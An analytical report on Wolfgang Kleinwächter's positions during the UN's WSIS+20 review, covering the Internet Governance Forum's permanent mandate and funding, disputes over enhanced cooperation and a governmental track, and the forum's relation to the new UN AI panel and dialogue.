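# Wolfgang Kleinwächter on the WSIS+20 review and the future of the Internet Governance Forum

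## Who is Wolfgang Kleinwächter, and what did the WSIS+20 review have to decide?

Wolfgang Kleinwächter is a professor emeritus at the University of Aarhus in Denmark and has worked on international Internet policy since the 1980s. In 2025 he took part in and commented on WSIS+20, a United Nations review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). The summit met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005 to agree how countries should spread digital technology and govern the Internet, and its follow-up process continues today. The review ended on 17 December 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted an outcome document by consensus. Governments had to decide the future of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting on Internet policy whose mandate was about to run out. They also had to work out how WSIS would fit with the agreements on digital policy and artificial intelligence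 that UN members had reached since the summit.

### A participant since 2002

Kleinwächter taught a master's course on Internet policy and regulation at Aarhus from 1997 to 2015. According to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's profile *Wolfgang Kleinwächter*, he was also a director of ICANN from 2013 to 2015. ICANN is the non-profit corporation that coordinates the domain name system, the Internet's directory of addresses. From 2014 to 2016 he was special ambassador of the NetMundial Initiative, which tried to carry on the work of a 2014 conference in São Paulo where governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups agreed on principles for Internet governance.

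He also took part in the original summit. He joined the WSIS Civil Society Bureau in 2002 and co-chaired the Internet Governance Caucus. In 2004 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed him to the Working Group on Internet Governance, which helped prepare for Tunis. He then advised Nitin Desai, the first chair of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), until 2010. (The commission says he started in 2006, but the IGF's entry, *Kleinwaechter, Wolfgang*, gives 2005.) From 2010 to 2012 he sat on a UN working group on improving the IGF, according to the CYBERSEC Forum's *Wolfgang Kleinwächter*.

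So in 2025 he was defending a definition and a forum he had helped design twenty years earlier. He knows firsthand what the negotiators of 2005 were arguing about, and he has a stake in how people now interpret the result.

Most of his arguments about the review appeared on CircleID, an online publication on Internet infrastructure and policy. He has written there since 2011, and his author page, *Wolfgang Kleinwächter*, lists an "Internet Governance Outlook" nearly every January since 2013. He also advises DENIC, which runs the registry for Germany's .de domain and publishes regular reports on the same negotiations.

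His direct contribution to WSIS+20 included a statement to an online consultation on 10 June 2025. In *Enhancing Multistakeholder Cooperation*, Kleinwächter (2025) responded one by one to the governments that had addressed the review eleven days earlier. He agreed with the developing countries' group, the G77 and China, on closing the digital divide, and with the European Union and Switzerland on giving outsiders a formal channel into the process. He disagreed with Iran, Russia and the United States. He also complained that governments and everyone else were reading out statements in separate sessions, and that the review risked ending up as "two parallel processes".

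### What the summit agreed and what it left open

Kleinwächter (2024) recalls in a chapter on the history of WSIS that it was the first UN summit whose organisers officially invited business, civil society, academia and the technical community as participants. Nobody had settled how these groups and the governments would work together.

In Geneva, governments agreed on a declaration of principles that aimed for a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented" information society, and on a plan of action with eleven "action lines", or fields of work. They failed to agree on who would pay to close the digital divide and who would govern the Internet. One group of experts took up funding and another, the working group that included Kleinwächter, took up governance. A voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund was set up but, according to his CircleID article *WSIS+20*, was defunct by 2009. The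 working group proposed a new discussion forum but left open what role governments should have in governing the Internet.

The compromise is in the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). Under its working definition of Internet governance, governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", together develop and apply shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape "the evolution and ...".

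The phrase "evolution and use" makes that definition broad. The working group had considered and rejected a narrow one confined to technical matters such as names and addresses. Elsewhere in the Tunis Agenda, governments added that Internet governance includes security, development and questions about how people use the network. Kleinwächter relies on that breadth when he argues that newer subjects, including AI, fall under principles the UN already has. He concedes the "diplomatic ambiguity" of another phrase in the definition, "in their respective roles", which commits governments to working with others without settling who makes the final decision.

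Paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda makes authority over Internet-related public policy "the sovereign right of States", but paragraph 55 credits the existing arrangements, with the private sector leading day-to-day operations, for making the Internet robust. Supporters of the multistakeholder approach, in which governments, business, civil society and the technical community make policy together, can therefore quote the agenda in good faith, as can governments that want multilateral policy-making, among states alone.

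The phrase "enhanced cooperation" is the clearest case. In 2005 the US Department of Commerce had to authorise every change to the root zone file, the master list at the top of the domain name system. Some governments saw this as a breach of the sovereign equality of states and wanted an intergovernmental council; others wanted to leave the system in private hands. The negotiators agreed on a "process towards enhanced cooperation" that would let governments carry out their roles "on an equal footing", but did not specify where it should lead. It could have ended with a new intergovernmental body or simply with the United States giving up its special role.

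Kleinwächter considers the matter settled in 2016, when the US government gave up its oversight and became one of some 170 members of ICANN's committee of governments. He has a good case on the root zone. But paragraph 69, which contains the phrase "enhanced cooperation", covers "international public policy issues pertaining to the Internet" in general, and those go beyond the supervision of the root zone file. Governments that still invoke enhanced cooperation therefore have some support in the text.

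### A forum for discussion

Paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda gives the IGF twelve tasks, most of which involve discussion or sharing information. The forum is to discuss public policy on the main elements of Internet governance, bring together bodies whose work overlaps, take up subjects that no existing body covers, exchange good practice, help developing countries build expertise, and publish its proceedings. It is also to identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". Finally, it is to continually assess how far Internet governance lives up to the WSIS principles, which is a harder task.

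Under paragraph 77, the forum has no oversight function, replaces no existing institution, takes no part in running the Internet and is "non-binding", so a recommendation from an IGF meeting obliges nobody to act. The forum's supporters have long seen this as both a protection and a weakness. At a closed meeting of experts in January 2021, which Kleinwächter summarised in *Framing the Internet Governance Debate*, on CircleID, participants complained that the results of the forum's discussions did not reach the officials negotiating on the same subjects elsewhere. They wanted its output to have a "landing place" without the forum becoming a negotiating body.

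The IGF grew within those limits. Its first meeting took place in Athens in 2006, and its December 2024 meeting in Riyadh drew more than 11,000 participants, in person and online. Working groups now operate between the annual meetings, an appointed Multistakeholder Advisory Group prepares the programme, and more than 170 national, regional and youth forums have formed around the world.

The IGF's future was still not secure, because the Tunis negotiators had asked the Secretary-General to examine within five years whether the forum should continue. The Internet Governance Forum's *WSIS+20 and IGF+20 Review by the UN General Assembly (2025)* records two renewals, one in 2010 for the five years to 2015 and another in 2015, at the ten-year review of WSIS, for 2016 to 2025. The second renewal expired as the twenty-year review fell due.

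### The Global Digital Compact and the two AI bodies

Before that review began, UN members negotiated a second general agreement on digital policy, the *Global Digital Compact* (GDC). They adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider agreement on international cooperation. The *Global Digital Compact* sets out members' objectives, principles and commitments for the non-military domain, reaffirms their commitment to the outcomes of WSIS, and commits them to using existing processes.

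Governments helped the IGF in one respect when they recognised it in the compact as "the primary multistakeholder platform for discussion of Internet governance issues", wording that Kleinwächter has cited repeatedly since. But the compact also has its own support and review arrangements. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies supports its implementation, and a high-level meeting will review progress in 2027. Governments also used the compact to launch new work on AI.

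They decided in the compact to create a scientific panel and a policy dialogue on AI. They settled the details of both bodies eleven months later in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution does not cover military uses of AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff are ineligible, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

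Governments and other stakeholders are supposed to discuss that evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside another UN event. The programme has a plenary session open to all stakeholder groups, with a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions on topics such as safety, human rights, capacity in developing countries and the compatibility of national rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary.

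In these respects the Dialogue resembles a small IGF for a single technology. But one provision of the resolution has no counterpart in paragraph 72. It requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to hold intergovernmental consultations to reach "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", which will feed into the GDC review. Other stakeholders may contribute. The resolution does not mention the IGF. The Assembly may also consider at the 2027 review whether both bodies should continue.

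Both have now begun. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in a recorded vote of 117 to two, for terms starting in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published its 50-page first report on 1 July 2026, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026*. The first full Dialogue followed in Geneva that month, and the second will take place in New York in May 2027.

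### The review, step by step

Most of the dates come from Kleinwächter's articles and the preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025).

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22 September 2024 | UN members adopt the GDC. |
| 19 December 2024 | The General Assembly outlines the review in resolution 79/194 and calls for the participation of all stakeholders. |
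| 27 March 2025 | The Assembly adopts the detailed procedure. |
| 21 May 2025 | The two co-facilitators, the UN ambassadors of Albania and Kenya, publish a road map. |
| 30 May to 10 June 2025 | Governments hold a first round of consultations in New York; two online sessions for other stakeholders follow. |
| June and July 2025 | The co-facilitators issue an "Elements Paper", which participants discuss at the IGF in Norway and the WSIS Forum in Geneva. |
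| 26 August 2025 | The Assembly sets up the two AI bodies. |
| End of August 2025 | The co-facilitators publish a "Zero Draft" and receive more than 100 written comments. |
| 7 November 2025 | A first revision appears. |
| 9 December 2025 | Governments open the final negotiations on a second revision, with other stakeholders shut out. |
| 17 December 2025 | The Assembly adopts the outcome document by consensus. |

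Shortly before the co-facilitators published their first full draft, UN members decided in the AI resolution where the UN would discuss AI. The review could do little more than take account of that decision.

### What governments had to settle

The IGF's status was the only question with a deadline. Governments could let the forum lapse, extend it for another fixed term or make it permanent, and they eventually made it permanent. Keeping it meant they also had to consider whether to leave paragraph 72 unchanged, who would pay, and whether governments should have a larger role.

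AI raised a different problem, because separate UN decisions had given both the IGF and the Dialogue a role in discussing it, and nobody had specified how the two should relate. The IGF's mandate covers emerging issues, and one of its policy networks had already produced a report on AI in 2023. The Dialogue was given a mandate specifically for AI, and its work could lead to an agreement among governments.

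How to coordinate UN processes was the most diffuse of the three questions. Since 2005 governments had opened separate talks on cybersecurity, digital trade, human rights online and AI, mostly outside WSIS. The GDC then covered many of the same topics as the WSIS action lines. Its follow-up office is in New York, while the IGF secretariat and much of the WSIS machinery are in Geneva. As the review year began, Kleinwächter wrote in *Internet Governance Outlook 2025*, on CircleID, that bringing these processes together was "a big challenge but a great opportunity". Duplication also affects who can attend. Governments acknowledged in the outcome document that many developing countries lack the money, expertise and institutions to take full part in digital policy-making, and each extra forum requires them to send another delegation.

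## Did he want a permanent Internet Governance Forum, and on what terms?

On 10 June 2025 Kleinwächter told the WSIS+20 review's online consultation that he supported all proposals to make the IGF a permanent institution with stable financing, which was more than he had asked for six months earlier. After the December 2024 forum, he wrote in *IGF 2024 in Riyadh*, on CircleID, that governments had no need to reopen the details of the IGF's mandate, because paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda was flexible enough for the digital problems of the next decade. In his outlook for 2025, also on CircleID, he proposed extending the existing mandate and annexing a "to do list" of improvements, but did not say how long the extension should last.

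He did not explain why he was now asking for permanence, but it fits the reasons he had already given. He reported that many participants at Riyadh wanted governments to treat the renewal as a technical task, not a "bargaining chip", since heads of state had just recognised the forum in the GDC. In the outlook he gave the same warning himself, arguing that the IGF was too valuable for big powers to trade over and that a debate about the details of its mandate would waste time. If the forum needs renewing every ten years, any government willing to hold up the renewal can demand something in return. Permanence removes that opportunity.

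He did not weigh one drawback of permanence, which is that without expiry dates governments no longer have to decide whether the forum is still worth keeping. The UN General Assembly's outcome document includes a milder check, asking the IGF to report each year to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development on its improvements.

### Weak output and a small budget

Kleinwächter did not think the forum was working well enough. He wrote that it was "virtually absent from the world news" and that few people outside its own community noticed its output. He found the hundred pages of results confusing and wanted short summaries sent straight to negotiators and company executives. The Leadership Panel, a group of prominent people whom the Secretary-General appoints to raise the forum's profile, had been discussing a paper called "The Internet We Want" since 2023 without finishing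 it. The forum had also not carried out all the recommendations of a UN working group in 2012 and an expert meeting in 2022.

He blamed much of this on money. Voluntary donors pay for the secretariat through a trust fund run by the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA), while the host country pays most of the cost of the annual meeting. Figures in *The IGF funding ledger and the shape of the programme*, from the trade publication BTW Media, support him. The planned budget was about $2.8 million a year for 2017 to 2025, but the forum spent only about $900,000 in 2017 and $1.12 million in 2023. In 2025 the secretariat could afford to support four working groups between annual meetings, fewer than people wanted.

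By then, though, the forum was no longer short of cash. The United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026) records contributions of $2.42 million in 2025, spending of $1.90 million, and $3.25 million still available at the end of the year, enough for about twenty months at that rate. Keeping some of that money back was sensible, because most donors pledge for one year at a time, and managers hold at least $1 million in reserve. The forum's problem was unpredictable income, which makes it hard to hire permanent staff. Better editing would also do more than a bigger budget to address some of Kleinwächter's complaints, such as the length of the output.

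He wanted the money to come from many sources, so that no government or company could "buy" the forum. He also thought it "a shame" that the biggest Internet companies paid so little towards a stable network from which they profit, and he named TikTok, Meta, Google, Apple, Alibaba and Microsoft. The IGF's *Status of Donors' Contributions*, which covers 2006 to 2 February 2026, supports his complaint. It lists a total of $310,000 from Facebook, $150,000 each from Google and Microsoft, $40,000 from Amazon and $17,864 from TikTok, and nothing from Apple or Alibaba. A separate row credits Meta with $260,000, but it repeats Facebook's payments one year earlier and looks like a duplicate. The five companies together gave about a quarter as much as the government of Finland, the largest donor at $2.73 million. The corporate share may be somewhat higher, because companies also pay staff to organise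 sessions, and two foundations on the list manage money for other donors.

According to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #222 IGF Support Association*, Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the Internet's basic protocols, argued that making the forum permanent, with support from the regular UN budget, would give it stability. Kleinwächter asked for a "stable" and "diversified" funding mechanism but did not specify how much should come from the UN.

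### Why "enhanced cooperation" came back

The Tunis negotiators used the phrase "enhanced cooperation" to put off their dispute over the US government's control of the root zone file. Governments then spent years trying to agree on what the phrase required. Two working groups under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development studied the question, and neither produced a new institution.

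Kleinwächter argues that the US handover of 2016 ended the matter by putting governments on an equal footing within ICANN. The handover is known as the IANA transition, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, the set of functions that includes maintaining the root zone. Oversight passed to ICANN's "empowered community", the bodies within ICANN that can hold its board to account. He told the June consultation that reopening the question would be "a waste of time". The Internet Governance Project, a Georgia Institute of Technology research group that disagrees with him about much else, also told the review that the transition had made the term obsolete.

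Several governments still considered the matter open. The General Assembly noted a need for "continued dialogue and work" on enhanced cooperation in the December 2024 resolution that launched the review, which Kleinwächter found confusing. Two months earlier, Russia had proposed a separate intergovernmental platform within the UN for "discussing and making decisions" on Internet governance. Iran asked the review to make enhanced cooperation a priority.

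These governments could reply that the Tunis wording covers much more than the root zone, and the Internet Governance Project conceded something close to this after the review. Its researchers described enhanced cooperation as an attempt to implement the distinct role that the Tunis definition gives to states. They think the attempt will keep failing because nobody can separate the roles in practice. On their account, the end of US oversight removed the original grievance but did not resolve the larger disagreement about authority.

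In paragraph 91 of the outcome document, the Assembly reaffirmed the Geneva and Tunis provisions, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation", and in paragraph 92 it recalled the second working group. It set up no new process to carry out those provisions, and Kleinwächter reports that Iran was dissatisfied.

### A track for governments

The same disagreement resurfaced in the final talks in a proposal about the IGF itself. In his CircleID article on the outcome, Kleinwächter wrote that Russia, some governments from the Global South and others wanted an "IGF governmental track" that could negotiate recommendations. He saw this as enhanced cooperation "via a backdoor".

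Supporters of the idea would describe it differently. Global Partners Digital (2025), an organisation that coordinated civil society's part in the review, reported that members of the G77 saw a "governance deficit" in which governments and companies in the Global North increasingly shaped decisions that affected developing countries. A meeting where states deal with one another as equals would appeal to a government that cannot send experts to dozens of technical and commercial bodies. The multistakeholder approach promises equal access, but well-funded organisations find it much easier to keep attending.

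In his Riyadh article, Kleinwächter had listed a regular governmental track among the IGF's recent improvements. But he objected to an independent governmental track with the power to negotiate, which he thought would change the nature of the forum.

In paragraph 101, the compromise, the Assembly called on the IGF to broaden participation by working on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". Kleinwächter called the wording "partly confusing" but accepted it, because it invites governments to do more without excluding the other stakeholders. The Internet Governance Project describes the result as a governmental track, a term the Assembly avoided, and considers it "not a bad idea" if governments then discuss their positions with the other groups. Paragraph 101 does not settle who sets the agenda, whether the other participants may speak or only listen, or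 whether the dialogue may adopt conclusions.

### Nine days in December

According to Kleinwächter, nobody challenged making the forum permanent, but the proposal was nearly lost along with the rest of the text. Governments began reviewing the second revision line by line on 9 December 2025. By 11 December they had put most of its 127 paragraphs in brackets, which mark disputed text. The co-facilitators then sent out a third revision under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless somebody objects before a deadline. On 12 December a handful of governments objected to 55 paragraphs, or 43 per cent of the document. The United States said it could not support the text and indicated it would probably call for a vote.

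A fourth revision, which the UN General Assembly dated 13 December, also met opposition. The Assembly's president worked out a final version overnight, and delegations received it on the morning of 16 December, as the high-level meeting opened. Governments had shut everyone else out of the room, so Kleinwächter presumably heard much of this from people who were there.

Kleinwächter's article lists several objections to the package. The G77 and China found it too weak because it contained no clear funding for closing the digital divide and no larger role for governments in Internet governance. Russia disliked the role given to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. The United States rejected all references to gender, climate and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. It had already voted against a preparatory resolution in April, which worried IGF supporters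 because the country had backed the multistakeholder approach for twenty years. Leading American technology organisations wrote to the State Department asking it to maintain that support.

The US delegation spoke last on 17 December. It recorded its reservations, said it would continue to support the multistakeholder approach, and did not ask for a vote. Its objections were to the development and social passages, so its position on the forum was closer to Kleinwächter's than to Russia's or Iran's.

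### Did the multistakeholder approach grow stronger?

Kleinwächter says one of the review's achievements is that the multistakeholder approach came out stronger than in 2005 or 2015. As evidence, he counts how often "multistakeholder" and "stakeholders" appear in the three main texts. The last column of the table below gives his counts as rates.

| Text | References | Paragraphs | References per 100 paragraphs |
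| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tunis Agenda, 2005 | 22 | 122 | 18 |
| Ten-year review, 2015 | 19 | 71 | 27 |
| Outcome document, 2025 | 51 | 127 | 40 |

The rate rose by about half at each step and more than doubled over twenty years. The raw totals would not show the first rise, because the 2015 text is much shorter than the Tunis Agenda and has fewer references. But paragraphs vary in length, so a rate per thousand words would be a fairer measure.

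A bigger difficulty is that the words are used for many purposes. In paragraph 77 the Assembly calls on "all stakeholders" to support independent media, which has nothing to do with who makes Internet policy. The word also appears in the name of the Multistakeholder Advisory Group. Even the passage on governmental dialogue in paragraph 101, a concession to those who wanted more for states, adds two references to "stakeholders". Negotiators can also repeat a principle because they have agreed on nothing firmer, and Kleinwächter writes that many governments give the model "just lip service".

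Particular paragraphs are better evidence. In paragraph 91 the Assembly recognised that Internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature", and in paragraph 100 it called on UN bodies to take the IGF's results into account. It also took note of the São Paulo Guidelines, which Kleinwächter had asked for in June, although this commits nobody to following them. These are modest gains, and the phrase "respective roles" still qualifies them. The RCC, an intergovernmental communications body for Russia and its neighbours, even lists "consolidating a multilateral approach to Internet governance" among the things the Assembly's document advocates. Translation may explain some of that, but it shows how little the wording limits interpretation.

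### Inside or outside the UN

The Internet Governance Project took a more radical position, circulating a paper at the June 2025 IGF in Norway that called for an end to WSIS. Its researchers argue that the Internet community was governing itself between 1996 and 2000, before the summit, and that governments began WSIS partly to win back control. They say private investment has driven most of the growth in connectivity since then. Ending the process would have made its participants ask what it was for and allowed the IGF to become a permanent, independent institution alongside ICANN.

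In its July submission the group set out how such a forum might work. The IGF would oversee its own mandate, with a UN commission merely advising. Each community would choose its own members of the Advisory Group, the Leadership Panel would disappear, and within three years half the money would come from outside the UN. (That last target is puzzling, because voluntary donors already paid for the secretariat.)

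Both camps wanted permanence but disagreed about where the forum should belong. The Project's researchers say the December decision brought the IGF "inside the multilateral system", and they wonder whether the UN will become more multistakeholder as a result or Internet governance more multilateral. The Secretary-General has convened the forum since 2006, and DESA already ran its trust fund, so "absorbed" is too strong a word for the change. In paragraph 99 the Assembly removed the expiry date, confirmed that DESA would host the secretariat, and promised "appropriate staffing and resources, in accordance with United Nations budgetary procedures".

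The reference to budgetary procedures gives the Project's worry the most support. If regular UN money becomes important to the forum, the governments that approve the UN budget will gain influence over the forum. Independence would remove that risk, but it might also give governments, the participants Kleinwächter most wants to attract, one less reason to come. His approach makes sense if the forum is meant to change how governments behave, while the Project's would better protect a forum whose value comes mainly from the work of other participants.

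### Money and reform in 2026

The Assembly did not settle the Forum's funding in December. In paragraph 103, it invited the Secretary-General to submit a proposal for "sustainable funding" during its 80th session, which ended in September 2026. "Not much time left", Kleinwächter remarked after the Assembly adopted the text without a vote. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, a non-profit organisation, had suggested allowing another year and specifying a mix of core UN funding and voluntary contributions, but governments adopted neither idea.

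Web searches turned up no such proposal, so it is unclear whether the Secretary-General submitted one or the Assembly acted on it. The timing was bad. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 billion budget for 2026 reflects deep cuts* reports that the Assembly approved a 2026 budget that largely followed the Secretary-General's plan to cut resources by 15 per cent and posts by almost 19 per cent.

In April 2026 DESA brought experts from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community to New York to discuss how to put the permanent mandate into effect. Their report, the IGF's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026), warns that support from the regular UN budget will probably be partial and that voluntary contributions will still have to cover most of the cost of staff, premises and activities. The forum now has a secure legal basis, but not the stable funding that Kleinwächter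 tied to permanence in June 2025.

Two large contributions eased the immediate pressure. Germany had paid in $1.17 million by early February, and ICANN announced a one-time contribution of $1 million in June, according to *ICANN Announces US$ 1 Million Contribution to Support the Internet Governance Forum* (Atohoun, 2026), a message to an African mailing list. Together they exceed the forum's total spending in 2025, but they also make it depend heavily on two donors, which Kleinwächter wanted to avoid. BTW Media reports that ICANN's board sought assurances that the secretariat would use the money only for its own operations and not for a proposed advocacy role outside ICANN's mission. Those terms are reasonable for a corporation with a narrow purpose, but they show that a donor can influence the forum without trying to "buy" it.

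The April report also amounts to the "to do list" that Kleinwächter had wanted governments to annex to the mandate. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) counts 68 recommendations; the published version lists 69 and calls them "observations and suggestions". Several match his complaints. The experts want concise output for different audiences, multi-year planning, ways to measure the forum's effect, and more money from technology and telecommunications companies. They also propose a one-year trial of "policy labs", small groups that would quickly advise on new issues without negotiating texts.

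The experts agreed with him on paragraph 101. They recommended a "Government Dialogue" that would adapt the ministerial meetings host countries already hold, "rather than a new track". Governments would say what they need from it, and other participants would help to plan it. The report cites as a model a 2025 meeting between governments and companies that Norway designed with participants. DENIC, which Kleinwächter advises, argues much as he does that a separate meeting of governments could in time turn the IGF into an intergovernmental organisation with a negotiating mandate. The experts' advice is not binding, however, and governments that wanted a stronger track can still press for one.

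Some changes have already begun. DENIC reports that the IGF chose four subjects from more than 60 proposals: AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and infrastructure. Four new policy networks will work on them, replacing the earlier policy networks and best practice forums. A new Advisory Group, led by Jennifer Chung of the domain registry DotAsia, met in Nairobi in June to prepare the 2026 forum. The forum is due there on 14–18 December and will be the first since the Assembly made the IGF permanent. Kenya had proposed the theme "Governing the Future of Intelligence", but some members thought "governing" sounded too much like "government", and others pointed out that "intelligence" could mean spying. CADE's *IGF 2026 extends deadline for session proposals* gives the final theme as "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility".

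## Should the forum or new UN bodies host the discussion of AI policy?

AI was already one of the forum's main subjects at the December 2024 meeting in Riyadh. More than 30 sessions and more than a dozen of the 57 summary messages dealt with it. Officials from the UN, the European Union, the Council of Europe, UNESCO, the G7 and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) presented their own work on AI. So did the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications.

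Kleinwächter called the presentations remarkable but warned in his CircleID article on the meeting that so many venues could fragment the discussion, duplicate work and waste resources. He worried most about developing countries, many of which cannot follow every process and "risk being sidelined".

A month later, in his outlook for 2025 on CircleID, he wrote that WSIS+20 had no need "to establish new institutions". He was writing about what WSIS+20 should do. Governments had already agreed in the GDC to create the Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and his article lists the UN's work on their terms among the year's AI events without objecting to either body. A search of his articles, reports and recorded remarks found no statement that the IGF should host the Dialogue. He argued for shared principles and, later, for formal links between the two.

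### From a definition to a venue

His argument begins with a dispute at Riyadh over what "AI governance" means. People already spoke of Internet, data, digital and cyber governance. One proposal was to talk about "governance in the digital age" in general and then work out what is specific to each field.

Kleinwächter thinks the Tunis definition could provide the general part of a definition of AI governance. He sees three main elements in it: it includes governments, business, civil society and the technical community; it has them cooperate on policy and decisions; and it covers both technical and policy questions. None of these is specific to the Internet, so he concludes that governments can use the Tunis definition as a starting point for defining AI governance.

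He made the same case in June 2025 at a reunion of the working group that had drafted the definition, according to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #79 Wgig+20 Glancing Backward and Looking Forward* (2025). William Drake, another former member, suggested new work on how Internet, data and AI governance relate, which implies he did not think the old definition had settled the matter.

Kleinwächter's argument holds up as a claim about where to start. But the definition carries over easily because it is so general. The same three terms could describe policy on medicines or air traffic. The definition guides governments on whom to involve and how, but leaves open what they should do about AI.

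Kleinwächter's argument leaves open where AI policy should be discussed. Internet governance has one agreed definition but many venues. ICANN coordinates domain names, the IGF hosts discussions, and governments negotiate on cybersecurity in a separate UN body. Someone could accept every step of his argument and still prefer a separate Dialogue on AI, run on the Tunis principles. In May 2026 he called AI governance "a child of Internet governance", and people who share his view point out that there would be no AI without the Internet. That dependence does not make the IGF the right host, since AI also depends on electricity and this does not make energy regulators the right hosts.

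His Riyadh warning is a better argument for limiting the number of venues, because small delegations have limited time and money however one defines AI governance. But it applies to any additional forum and gives no particular reason to keep the IGF rather than another venue.

### Data and algorithms

In his reports for DENIC, Kleinwächter describes the opposing view, that AI governance is a new phenomenon and needs new principles. He associates this view with business, computer science and mathematics. Its proponents argue that somebody has to coordinate the Internet's critical resources, domain names and IP addresses, while the critical resources for AI are data and algorithms, which by their nature cannot be coordinated globally. Kleinwächter adds that the American companies now leading in AI have little connection to the people who built the Internet in the 1990s or to their ideas.

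This is a good reason not to copy ICANN. If two organisations assigned the same domain name to different owners, users entering that name could reach different sites, so the system needs a single authoritative list. Two companies can train models on the same data without such a conflict. But the IGF has discussed privacy and cybercrime for years under the Tunis definition, and neither subject depends on a central list.

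Describing AI as data and algorithms also leaves out computing capacity. In Riyadh, the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, spoke of a gap in that capacity of about 63 gigawatts that only a handful of nations could fill. Governments would find it easier to agree about large data centres than about an algorithm that anyone can copy.

### Proposals to use the IGF

The forum has had a Policy Network on AI since 2023. At the June 2025 IGF in Norway, the network held a session on what the forum could contribute to AI governance. *IGF 2025 Global AI Governance* (Nisar, Zunair and colleagues, 2025) reports wide support for using the IGF and the network as platforms for global coordination. Panellists said that visas, funding and language kept people from the Global South out of intergovernmental meetings on AI, and researchers in the audience found the overlapping frameworks hard to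 navigate. The support is unsurprising because the network convened the session and the audience had chosen to attend an IGF, but the complaints about access match Kleinwächter's warning.

When the UN consulted on the new bodies, two civil society organisations, Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, asked it to embed the Dialogue in the IGF's open, bottom-up network, according to CADE's *GPD and ECNL call for rights-based design*. Their proposal went further than anything Kleinwächter is known to have requested. Like him, they wanted to avoid duplication, but they also feared that the Dialogue would otherwise copy the General Assembly's restrictive rules on participation.

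In a message to an ICANN mailing list (2025), Hosein Badran pointed out that the first draft of the AI resolution envisaged a new forum separate from the IGF. It would have first met in New York in September 2025, three months after the IGF in Norway, with support from the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office. Badran wondered where the money would come from.

Governments later moved the first full meeting to Geneva in 2026 but kept the Dialogue separate from the IGF. Kleinwächter reported in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment from July to September 2025* (2025) that a proposal to link the two "was not accepted", without saying who made it or whether he agreed with it. He noted that neither UN Secretary-General António Guterres nor the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, mentioned the IGF when they launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025. Many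 people criticised this in their comments on the WSIS+20 draft, and some asked for closer coordination between the Dialogue and the IGF's AI network. On AI, the final WSIS+20 text mostly refers readers to the GDC.

If the IGF had hosted the Dialogue, the intergovernmental consultations planned for 2027 would also have brought the forum close to the governmental negotiating track that Kleinwächter opposed in the WSIS+20 talks. He does not make this argument, but it gives anyone who wants to keep the IGF free of negotiations a reason to prefer two separate meetings.

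### A liaison in each direction

Once the two bodies existed on paper, Kleinwächter wrote in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025* that they "could become the universally accepted platform" for developing a global AI policy, although the UN's first steps had already caused new controversies.

Kleinwächter worried in 2026 that the new UN bodies had little contact with the Internet community. He could find only one Internet expert among the Panel's 40 members, the co-chair Maria Ressa, who had also co-chaired the IGF's Leadership Panel. He saw a similar gap in the IGF's own 40-member Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), even though the forum has an AI network.

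At EuroDIG, the European counterpart of the IGF, in Brussels on 27 May 2026, he proposed that the MAG and the Panel each nominate a liaison to the other. Otherwise, he said, the discussion might fragment and waste resources, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Review Outcomes and the Path to Implementation* (2026). Theresa Swinehart, a senior vice president at ICANN, supported links between the two fields. The organisers then included his proposal in the session's draft conclusions.

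EuroDIG's *Messages from Brussels* (2026) presents the proposal as a recommendation from the whole meeting. Kleinwächter also credited it to EuroDIG in his own reports, including DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in May 2026* (2026), so their readers would not learn that he had proposed it. He later described the liaisons as "non-voting", a condition that neither his remarks in Brussels nor EuroDIG's recommendation included.

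EuroDIG's text wrongly described the Panel as "established by WSIS+20", when it came from the GDC. Kleinwächter quoted the sentence without correcting it. If the review had created the Panel, the IGF could have argued that the two belonged to the same process and should be connected. As things stand, the Panel has no obligation to accept a liaison.

By the summer of 2026 nothing had come of the idea. Kleinwächter reported that it was "on the table" but needed more discussion, and that the MAG would consider links with other UN bodies later. His DENIC report on July and August covers four more MAG meetings but does not mention liaisons.

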